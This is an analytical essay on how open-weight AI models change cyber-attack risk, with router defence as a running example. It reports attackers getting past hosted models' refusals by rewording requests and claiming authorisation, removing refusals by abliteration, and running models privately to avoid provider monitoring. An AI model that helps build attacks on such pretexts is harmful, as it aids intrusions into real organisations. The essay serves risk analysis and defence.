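The best evidence that open-weight models can build useful attacks is the experiment in which GLM-5.3 exploited six Firefox releases. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) explain in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that the published fixes gave the model only part of what it needed. In one attempt, it used a fix to work out how to read and change the browser's memory, but Firefox's other protections still blocked its access to the target file. It diagnosed crashes, dropped approaches that failed and added further stages until the attack worked. Against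 the most recent versions, it also used an unpublished flaw. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

The cost of $1,000 per release leaves out the preparation. The team spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including early trials and work on a realistic test environment. That is about $17,000 per release, although an attacker could reuse somebody else's set-up. The team spent about as much on Chrome without managing to break into it.

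Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points out that an exploit is also only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox exploit, a criminal still has to get victims to visit a website. This objection is fair for browsers but weaker for routers, because an attacker can find internet-facing routers by scanning for them.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggested that the alarm might exceed the threat, because Kimi K3 had done poorly at building exploits. GLM-5.3 has since done much better. Open-weight models now seem able to build useful attacks, at least for attackers with some money and patience.

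### What refusals and monitoring prevent

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the AI security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that monitoring matters more than refusals. An attacker who used a hosted model had to keep opening fake accounts and talking the model into helping. Even if that worked, the provider kept a log that could later reveal the attacker's methods and targets. Saxe thinks this risk helped keep many attackers away from AI agents until June 2026, when GLM-5.2 gave them a capable agent they could run in private.

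Saxe expected large changes in criminal work as a result. One person could manage a team of agents that break into networks and spread through them, stepping in only occasionally. Agents could write custom malware and look for zero-days without supervision. They could also hold long, friendly conversations with investment scam victims in convincing everyday language. He predicted an underground market in access to such models, like existing markets in stolen passwords and malware.

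The recorded cases suggest that hosted controls hold back fewer attackers than Saxe assumed. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He was careless enough to edit his CV on the server he attacked from, and many of his prompts were vague. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged only ten policy violations in total. Each time, he toned down the request, repeated that he had permission, and got his answer.

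Other investigators found much the same. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that, in chat logs recovered by the security company Cisco Talos, hackers of all skill levels were using mostly closed models. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* adds that the hackers got past refusals without sophisticated tricks. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike* (2026) summarises a WIRED story about four hacking groups active between May and August. The groups used mostly Claude, along with some DeepSeek models, and often claimed to be doing authorised tests. One group compromised at least 15 organisations.

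However, while these cases show that hosted controls often fail, they can't be used to estimate how often the controls work, because by definition they involve people whom the controls did not stop. Somebody who gave up after two refusals, or switched to a private model to avoid the logs, would not appear in them.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) offers some evidence that stronger controls work. All but one of its misuse cases involved only the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more heavily guarded Fable and Mythos models. The exception was a case of illicit distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. But many attackers may not have needed a stronger model, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects.

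An attacker can also escape monitoring by running an ordinary open-weight model in private. Removing the refusals then helps only if the model would have refused. Ament and colleagues presented their Firefox work as a security exercise, and no provider of GLM-5.3 blocked any of it. When an attacker words requests carefully, most of the added danger therefore comes from publishing the weights, and removing the refusals adds little. Removing them does help people who say openly what they want. It may also help someone running a long attack, if the agent would otherwise stop on finding evidence that the victim is real.

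### Keeping the skill and running the model

There is fairly good evidence that abliterated models keep their skill, although models that reason step by step seem to lose a little. An abliterated GLM-5.3 may therefore be somewhat worse than the original at building exploits, but a small loss would rarely matter to someone who can run the model again.

Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that extra training on attacks could make an open-weight model more useful to criminals than a closed one. This is plausible, since training on security tasks raised scores far more than removing refusals did, but few criminals seem to have trained models this way.

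The best open-weight models are also hard to run. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which need about 750 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, far more than a home computer has. Saxe estimated that GLM-5.2 needs eight H200s, NVIDIA chips made for data centres. An attacker can rent this hardware, use a compressed version of the model that may be less capable, or pay somebody else to run it.

Paying is the easiest option, but ThreatDown (2026) found that most of what criminals sell as AI is a jailbreak of a mainstream model, resold access to one, or a fake whose seller takes the money and disappears. In the first two cases, the buyer is still using a hosted model, and its provider can cut off the seller. ThreatDown published this in July, weeks after Saxe predicted an underground market, so it is weak evidence against his prediction. Luciferus, which came to light in August, may be the kind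 of service he predicted.

Uren thinks hardware is no longer an obstacle for ordinary crime. He says the hacker who attacked the 14 companies could now get the same degree of automation from Qwen 3.6, which people can run on their own machines. He cites no test of this, and AISI's finding that open-weight models lag further behind on long attacks than on short tasks gives some reason to doubt it.

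A refusal is most likely to stop beginners, who may not know how to reword a request, but they are also the least able to set up a 753-billion-parameter model. An uncensored model therefore helps only attackers who can install it but can't get past a refusal. This group may be small, though ready-made tools are probably making it larger. CrowdStrike's report on the four groups, described in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026), found that the two with simple harnesses still broke into numerous organisations. The company concluded that engineering complexity is not the main barrier to running such campaigns at scale.

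### Measuring uplift

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with a model than they would with the next best means, which may be a hosted model, an ordinary open-weight model, an older hacking tool or working by hand. Someone who hijacks routers by trying factory passwords gets no uplift from a model's skill at building exploits, because they don't need an exploit.

Suppose 100 people want to break into routers but need a model's help. Hosted models already help 60 of them. Another 30 cannot use any model well enough to benefit. The remaining 10 could use one, but the controls on hosted models stop them, and they cannot get past an open-weight model's refusals. If uncensored models become available, these 10 can attack too, and the number of capable attackers rises from 60 to 70, or by about 17%.

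The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured:

| Change to the example | Capable without uncensored models | Capable with them | Newly enabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| Half of the 10 cannot obtain or run the model | 60 | 65 | 5 |
| Better hosted controls stop another 30 | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| Easier tools let 20 more people use a model, and hosted controls stop all 20 | 60 | 90 | 30 |

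Uncensored models matter more when the controls on hosted models improve. Without uncensored models, better controls would halve the number of capable attackers, from 60 to 30. With them, the number would stay at 70, because everyone the providers newly stop could use an uncensored model instead. But if hosted models help nearly anyone who claims to have permission, as Uren's evidence suggests, uncensored models enable few additional people.

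The last row assumes that hosted controls stop every newcomer. If the 20 newcomers got past the controls as often as the others do, hosted models would help about 77 of the 90 people able to use one, and uncensored models would enable only the other 13.

The number of attackers doesn't reflect changes in what each of them can do. Suppose each of the original 60 hijacks ten routers a month and each of the 10 newcomers hijacks five, so the newcomers add 50. Suppose also that three skilled groups among the 60 have made little use of hosted models because they fear the logs. Once they have a private model, each goes from 10 routers a month to 210. Together they add 600, twelve times as many as the newcomers, without increasing the number of attackers. Saxe's warning is mostly about groups like these. The FortiGate campaign, in which AI helped one small team work at a much larger scale, shows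 that the effect is realistic, though that team used hosted models.

The real numbers are probably changing. Judging by Cisco Talos' logs, hosted models already seem to help a large share of attackers. CrowdStrike expects low-skilled hackers to become much more dangerous over the next year, which would mean that more people can use a model. Neither company measured uplift, because neither compared attackers who had a model with similar attackers who did not.

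### Predictions and events since August

In *The Defender’s Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that an open-weight model due at the end of the month seemed likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He did not name the model, but his link led to GLM-5.3, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. Brockman had just seen OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face by combining unknown flaws with leaked passwords, and he thought ordinary attackers would soon be able to do the same. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), experts said in July that they expected easily jailbroken open-weight models to match that attack within months. OpenAI sells the security tools that Brockman recommends and competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, but he also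 admitted that OpenAI had underestimated its own models.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, took the other side in an October essay, *The cyber risk discourse is broken*. He argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level that made Mythos Preview seem so dangerous in April, yet more than a month after its weights came out, there was little public evidence that much had changed. He thought the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos itself had leaked in April. He expected incidents to accelerate, but not to jump suddenly.

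How much a quiet month shows depends on how soon the attacks would have become public. Some would take more than a month, because an attacker has to adopt the model and use it, a victim has to notice, and somebody has to publish. CrowdStrike's report on the four groups came out in late October, at least seven weeks after the latest activity it covered. On the same timetable, an attack with GLM-5.3 in early September would have become public only after Lambert wrote. Reporting can also be much faster. CrowdStrike described the China-linked ARTEX campaign within two weeks of its start.

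Suppose a reader starts with a 50% estimate that GLM-5.3 will lead to serious attacks, and thinks any such attacks have a 20% chance of becoming public within six weeks. Six weeks without news should lower that estimate only to about 44%. If the attacks have a 90% chance of becoming public within a year, a year without news should lower the estimate to about 9%.

Lambert's argument works better against people who expected an immediate catastrophe. He quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained Mythos. That view might imply an 80% chance of visible harm within six weeks, in which case the quiet period should cut 50% confidence in it to about 17%. The quiet period is much weaker evidence against Brockman's forecast of acceleration, which Lambert largely shares.

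Lambert wrote about the subject again on 30 October, after a run of critical vulnerability disclosures that some people called "Black October". He largely stood by the essay but said he was nervous about it, and that "fine" understated the expensive changes the software industry would have to make. He also pointed out that most of the trouble had so far affected companies running large digital products, which were finding and fixing flaws.

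The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports that attackers used PHP2Shell, one of the October flaws, to reach password data and two-factor authentication secrets at a European government body. It also reports signs of AI agents at work. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) says the ARTEX campaign used DeepSeek and another commercial model. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike* (2026), published on 3 November, adds that VAPOR PANDA carried out extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries and compromised an interior ministry in the Middle East. Later in November, Google described an AI system that turned patches into exploits and launched them.

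These attacks are serious enough that Lambert's statement that little had changed is out of date for AI-assisted hacking in general, though it still holds for uncensored models. The attackers whose models are known mostly used Claude, other hosted services or DeepSeek, and investigators have not traced any of these break-ins to a model with its refusals removed. The record since August supports Brockman's prediction of an acceleration, but it does not show that GLM-5.3 or any altered version was responsible.

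### Whether defenders gain more

Saxe expects defenders to gain more from AI than attackers will, despite his warning about GLM-5.2. Defenders are far more numerous and have far more computing power. They control the software under attack and can check it with AI before releasing it. They also have more room to improve, since a skilled and well-funded team could already break into almost any organisation by older methods. Saxe adds that AI good enough to help with scams has been available for a few years without transforming crime. He and Uren both conclude that trying to keep capable models away from attackers will eventually fail, and that governments and companies should concentrate on better defences.

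Brockman thinks AI may come to favour defenders too, once models write more secure code and can prove that programs are free of certain flaws. He gives a small example from his own website, where a publicly available OpenAI model found 13 problems in about 15 minutes. Many were probably not exploitable by themselves. The model then fixed the problems in about an hour by changing settings, removing an insecure component and moving the site to another host.

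Few critics of open-weight models deny that they help defenders. Fasano and colleagues believe that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what attackers can do, but that defenders can also benefit from its capabilities. Lambert thinks open models provide balance between attackers and defenders.

The disagreement is mostly about timing. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) reports on an open letter of 27 August, OpenAI's *Collective cyberdefense*, whose signatories expected AI-enabled attacks to become far more widespread within months. They asked leaders to give capable AI to defenders, starting with those who protect essential services. Many of the signing companies would profit from this, but the short time now available for patching supports their case.

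Between January and June 2026, attackers started using published exploits less than 48 hours after publication in 88% of the cases CrowdStrike measured, according to SiliconANGLE. The figure presumably covers only the exploits that attackers used, not everything published. *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in September attackers began exploiting a critical flaw in GitLab, a software-development platform, one day after its disclosure. Attacks this fast leave defenders little time, but neither finding shows that AI caused the speed.

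Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, and most users get them automatically. Brockman could let a model fix his website because he controlled the site. But a router's maker has to write the patch and its owner often has to install it by hand, so a defender who finds a flaw may have no way to fix the affected devices.

Finding a flaw can even make some owners less safe. Suppose 10,000 routers of the clinic's model are in use, and a friendly researcher uses AI to find a flaw in them. The maker publishes a patch, and 2,000 owners install it. The other 8,000 routers remain vulnerable, and anyone can now find the flaw by comparing the old and new firmware. According to Ament and colleagues, Anthropic has shown that Mythos can do this with Windows, whose source code is private. They have not tested whether open-weight models can do it too.

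If nobody else would have found the flaw, the 8,000 owners without the patch are worse off than before. If attackers would soon have found it anyway, the patch protects 2,000 owners and does the rest little harm. As open-weight models get better at finding flaws, it becomes more likely that somebody else would have found this one, which strengthens the case for finding and patching flaws. Even then, an attacker with the same model could still attack the 8,000 unpatched routers.

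Authorities can sometimes clean infected devices without the owners' involvement. Uren's newsletter reports that Canada's main intelligence service obtained a court warrant in June to remove a botnet's malware from servers, home routers and smart devices. But removing malware does not by itself fix the flaw that let it in.

Saxe's point that defenders can check software before releasing it applies to new routers, and a maker could use an uncensored model to look for flaws as easily as an intruder could. The benefit will come slowly because owners keep network hardware for so long. Even if every maker shipped flawless firmware from now on, many of today's routers would still be online in the 2030s.

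## Ways to reduce the risk

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer withhold the model, and governments can regulate only people within their reach. Neither can usually stop an attacker who already has a copy. Protections on the router itself still work after the weights are released, whichever model the attacker uses.

### Training a model for misuse before release

A developer that tests only the version of a model it plans to publish learns little about the versions other people will make from it. OpenAI tried to deal with this in August 2025, before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes a method called malicious fine-tuning, in which the developer trains its own model for misuse and then measures how dangerous it has become. For hacking, OpenAI trained gpt-oss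 as an agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. For biology, it trained gpt-oss with a web browser on tasks related to creating biological threats.

The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below "High", the level at which its rules call for stronger safeguards. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the larger gpt-oss model stayed below High in both fields, even after training with OpenAI's advanced systems. The results contributed to the decision to release the model.

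Testing what an open-weight model can do without its refusals tells a developer more than testing how well those refusals hold up, because other people can probably remove them from any such model. OpenAI had far more expertise and computing power than most criminals, so its attempt was probably stronger than theirs would have been at the time.

The test result can go out of date, though. Cornelißen, on the German site KIberblick, points out that GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2, so its whole improvement came from further training. By Z.ai's own figures, that training raised the ExploitBench score from 24.4% to 54.4%. On its Kimi site, Moonshot similarly describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training. In both cases the older model's weights came out first, so a well-funded group could have tried similar training on its own copy. A test of GLM-5.2 as released would have badly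 underestimated how capable the model could become with further training two months later.

A developer would therefore have to repeat the test as training methods and harnesses improve. If the result is bad after release, the developer can warn defenders but cannot recall the released weights.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published the weights on 28 August. In between, according to Axios, it let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Z.ai wrote that the model's hacking skill had improved faster than expected, with the largest gains in the later stages of exploitation. The company almost certainly expected some improvement, because it had trained the model on hacking tasks.

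The delay could have helped by making the safeguards harder to remove or by giving defenders time. There is little sign that it made the safeguards harder to remove. Fasano and colleagues, who easily got past the released model's refusals, concluded that Z.ai had released it "without meaningful safeguards". They did not test the model as it stood on 14 August, so Z.ai may have strengthened safeguards that were even weaker then. Cornelißen thinks outsiders cannot judge what the delay achieved.

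Z.ai's two-week delay gave defenders a very short head start. In Anthropic's open-source scanning project, a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. A partner who found a flaw with GLM-5.3 on the first day would typically have seen a patch just as the weights came out, before most owners could install it. Project Glasswing gave defenders about ten times as long, since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 143 days before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, but many of the flaws found in that time still had no patch.

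Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 also requires any company that sells access to AI models and has more than $10 billion in revenue over 12 months to pass a Z.ai security review before using the model commercially. The condition formally still applies after release, but it affects only very large cloud companies, which already have reasons to watch for misuse, and criminals can ignore it. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, released a day before the main model, has a standard open licence without this condition.

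Z.ai acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people modify or use the model once the weights were public. However, its plan also includes an offer to scan open-source projects for flaws with a GLM model. This still helps after the weights are released, because attackers cannot exploit a flaw that a maintainer has fixed.

### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot AI tried to limit the model's hacking skills by removing material related to cyberattacks from its training before the open release. The company launched the model on its own services on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November.

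According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot noticed that its model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as training went on. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the later exercises. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

The company then compared versions of the model on an in-house test of recently published flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of its choice with the usual protections on. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the release version solved 81.0%, and the older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

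The cuts therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Maier considers this more modest than Moonshot's presentation suggests, and the real effect may be even smaller. The three percentages, along with the 85.7% that Moonshot reports for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, all fit a test of just 21 tasks, with 19, 17, 7 and 18 solved respectively. If the test was that small, the model solved only two fewer tasks after the cuts, which could easily be chance. The rise from 7 to 17 since K3 is too large to be chance.

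No outside test of K3.1 Pro's hacking skill appears to be public yet. The British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, examined the earlier K3. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives K3's ExploitBench score as 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top US models. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, and K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution when the two agencies ran it. K3 got a similar score, 33.3%, on Moonshot's own test, but there it achieved arbitrary code execution in a third of the tasks. Moonshot's test must therefore be much easier for the model, so 81% on it is weak evidence of how K3.1 Pro would do against a browser engine.

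Moonshot says it aims to avoid advancing the state of the art in hacking through open weights. It says closed models released three or more months earlier are still better at hacking than K3.1 Pro. Moonshot also argues that open access helps defenders, for instance in checking old code that rarely gets a security review, and that hacking skill should spread gradually. Maier takes the argument seriously but notes that nobody outside the company can check the comparison with closed models.

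Even if Moonshot keeps to this rule, open-weight models can still improve as fast as closed ones, as long as they stay three months behind. Whether that is safe depends on how much defenders can fix in three months, which for routers is not much. The rule also applies only to Moonshot. By Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash is slightly better at building exploits than K3.1 Pro, and attackers can use it instead.

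Removing a skill is harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because abliteration cannot bring the skill back. Someone with the weights could still restore what Moonshot removed by training the model on security tasks. This would be expensive with nearly 3 trillion parameters, but nobody outside the company knows how expensive. Moonshot could estimate the cost by training its own model for misuse, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

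### What governments can require

A US executive order of 2 June 2026 concerns the review of cyber-capable models. A review can keep dangerous weights private only if it happens before release and the developer must accept the outcome. An American order cannot easily stop Z.ai or Moonshot from publishing weights in China. The government could pressure Hugging Face, an American company, but copies would remain elsewhere. Axios reported in August that the Trump administration still appeared to be considering ways to regulate open weights, so the June order evidently did not settle how to treat them.

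In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) also issued a call to action. It creates no legal duties, so it helps only where organisations choose to act on it.

Rules about routers themselves don't depend on who has which AI model. The largest recent rule is from the US, where the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) on 23 March 2026 added all foreign-produced consumer routers to its Covered List of equipment that it considers an unacceptable security risk. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Consumer-Grade Routers to Covered List* (2026), new models of these routers can no longer get the radio equipment authorisation they need, but existing authorisations remain valid unless the FCC takes further action.

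The rule covers routers produced in any foreign country, including allies, and counts design and development, as well as assembly, as production. A maker can ask the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security for an exemption of up to 18 months, but must describe its ownership, supply chain and plans to move manufacturing to the United States. The day after the rule took effect, the law firm wrote that neither department had granted an exemption.

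The rule could have stopped makers from patching foreign routers already in American homes. Once equipment is on the Covered List, its maker may not change it, even in ways that normally need no approval, and such changes can include software updates. To prevent this, the FCC issued a waiver the same day. It allows firmware and software updates that reduce harm to consumers, including patches for vulnerabilities and changes that keep a router working with new operating systems.

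As first issued, the waiver lasts at least until 1 March 2027. Suppose a researcher privately reported a flaw to a foreign maker on 5 December 2026 and waited the customary 90 days before publishing it. The flaw would become public on 5 March, four days after the guaranteed period ends. If the FCC let the waiver lapse, the maker could have a finished patch but no permission to send it to American customers, while anyone could read about the flaw. Extending the waiver would have little downside, and there is no obvious security reason to let it lapse.

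The block also does nothing about the age of routers, because a router's country of origin does not determine how long its maker will patch it. Officials justified the block by citing the Volt, Flax and Salt Typhoon attacks on American infrastructure, which involved foreign-produced routers. Makers are allowed to keep selling models that already have authorisation, so the rule could even leave older designs in shops for longer.

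The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, requires makers from 11 September 2026 to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. The maker must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. All three go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Makers must report severe security incidents affecting a product on a similar timetable, with the final report due within a month of the fuller notification. They must also inform affected users.

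The reporting duty covers products already on the market, including old routers. It doesn't require the maker to patch them, and it starts only when the maker learns that attackers are using a flaw. A maker that has stopped supporting a product may never learn this. The duty could still help router owners, because attackers often use a flaw on many devices for months before the public hears about it.

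Most of the Act's other requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Makers will then have to provide security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years, and turn on automatic security updates by default where that suits the product. These rules will probably improve router security more than the reporting duty will, but they apply to products sold after that date, so most routers now in people's homes won't be covered.

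### Protecting the router

The most useful thing an owner can do immediately is usually to turn on automatic updates, because few people install updates by hand. This works only as long as the maker keeps patching the model, and Tay and colleagues found many models that were vulnerable even with the newest firmware. The maker also has to protect its update system, since an intruder who took it over could send malicious firmware to every customer.

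The owner can also block access to the router's settings page from the internet. Most households never need to change their settings from outside. Companies that do can require staff to connect to a separate, protected network first. If the FortiGate victims had done this, the attacker would have had to find another way in. Blocking access from the internet does not stop an attacker who already controls a computer inside the network, and it doesn't protect functions that must be reachable from the internet, such as the gateway that lets staff connect from home.

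Strong sign-in means a long password that the owner uses nowhere else and, where the device allows it, a second check such as a security key. It would have stopped the FortiGate attacker's password guessing, and it would stop much of the Russian activity that relies on factory passwords. It does not help against a flaw that bypasses the password, like the one in the veterinary clinic's router, so an owner who has only changed the password may feel safer than they are.

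When a maker no longer supports a router, the only lasting fix is to replace it. It helps to check how long the maker promises updates before buying a new one, because a model that has been on sale for years may have little support left. Many households get their router from their internet provider, which knows which models it has supplied and could replace the unsupported ones. This would also protect people who would never think to check.

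### A million routers with the same flaw

A made-up example can show how much each measure might achieve. A million routers of one model share a flaw that lets anyone who can open the settings page skip the password. A researcher reports it to the maker in month 0, and the maker releases a patch in month 3. Half the owners install it within a month, and the others never do. In month 7, an open-weight model becomes able to find the flaw without help, and 500,000 routers are still exposed.

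The table changes one thing at a time, except in the last row. It also shows what happens if the maker has ended support and never writes a patch.

| Change to the example | Exposed, router supported | Exposed, support ended |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Patch ready in month 1 | 500,000 | Not possible |
| Open-weight model arrives six months later | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Every owner sets a strong password | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
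| 30% of owners replace the router with a safe one | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| 80% of owners close the settings page to the internet | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| 90% of routers update automatically | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 80% close the page and 90% update automatically | 10,000 | 200,000 |

For supported routers, automatic updates reduce the number of vulnerable routers the most. They patch 900,000 routers, and half the owners of the other 100,000 install the patch by hand. The figures for closed pages count only routers that a stranger could attack from the internet. The table assumes that owners who close the page or replace the router are as likely as others to install the patch.

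Delaying the open-weight model would protect no additional routers in this example because the remaining owners would not use the extra time to update or replace theirs. If 10,000 of them a month did so after month 7, a two-week delay would protect about 5,000 routers and a six-month delay 60,000. A delay matters much more if the model would otherwise arrive before the patch. If the model had been able to find the flaw in month 2, all one million routers would have been exposed. Delaying the model by two months, or finishing the patch two months earlier, would have halved that number.

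Attacks may also start before month 7. If a model can work out the flaw from the patch, as the best agent in Wijayadi and colleagues' tests usually did with other programs, attackers can begin in month 3, when nearly every router is still unpatched.

The total exposure then depends on how quickly owners install the patch. If half of them install it at a steady rate during the first month, the total between months 3 and 7 is 2.25 million router-months (one router-month is one router left unpatched for one month). If 90% of routers update automatically within hours, and half the remaining owners install the patch during the first month, the total is 225,000 router-months.

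Even a short delay in sending out the patch makes a large difference on this measure. Makers often send updates to a few devices first, so that a faulty one does not disable every router at once. If this delayed the patch by an extra week for the 900,000 routers that update automatically, it would add about 207,000 router-months and nearly double the total. Makers still have good reason to test a patch on real devices, but they should do as much of that testing as possible before releasing the patch to any customers.

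Automatic updates don't help routers without support, because no new updates are released for them. The table's column for unsupported routers may be closer to the real situation, since about 97% of the vulnerable devices that Tay and colleagues counted online no longer had support. Owners of those devices can block access to the settings page from the internet today, which would keep out many attackers, but they will eventually need a new router.
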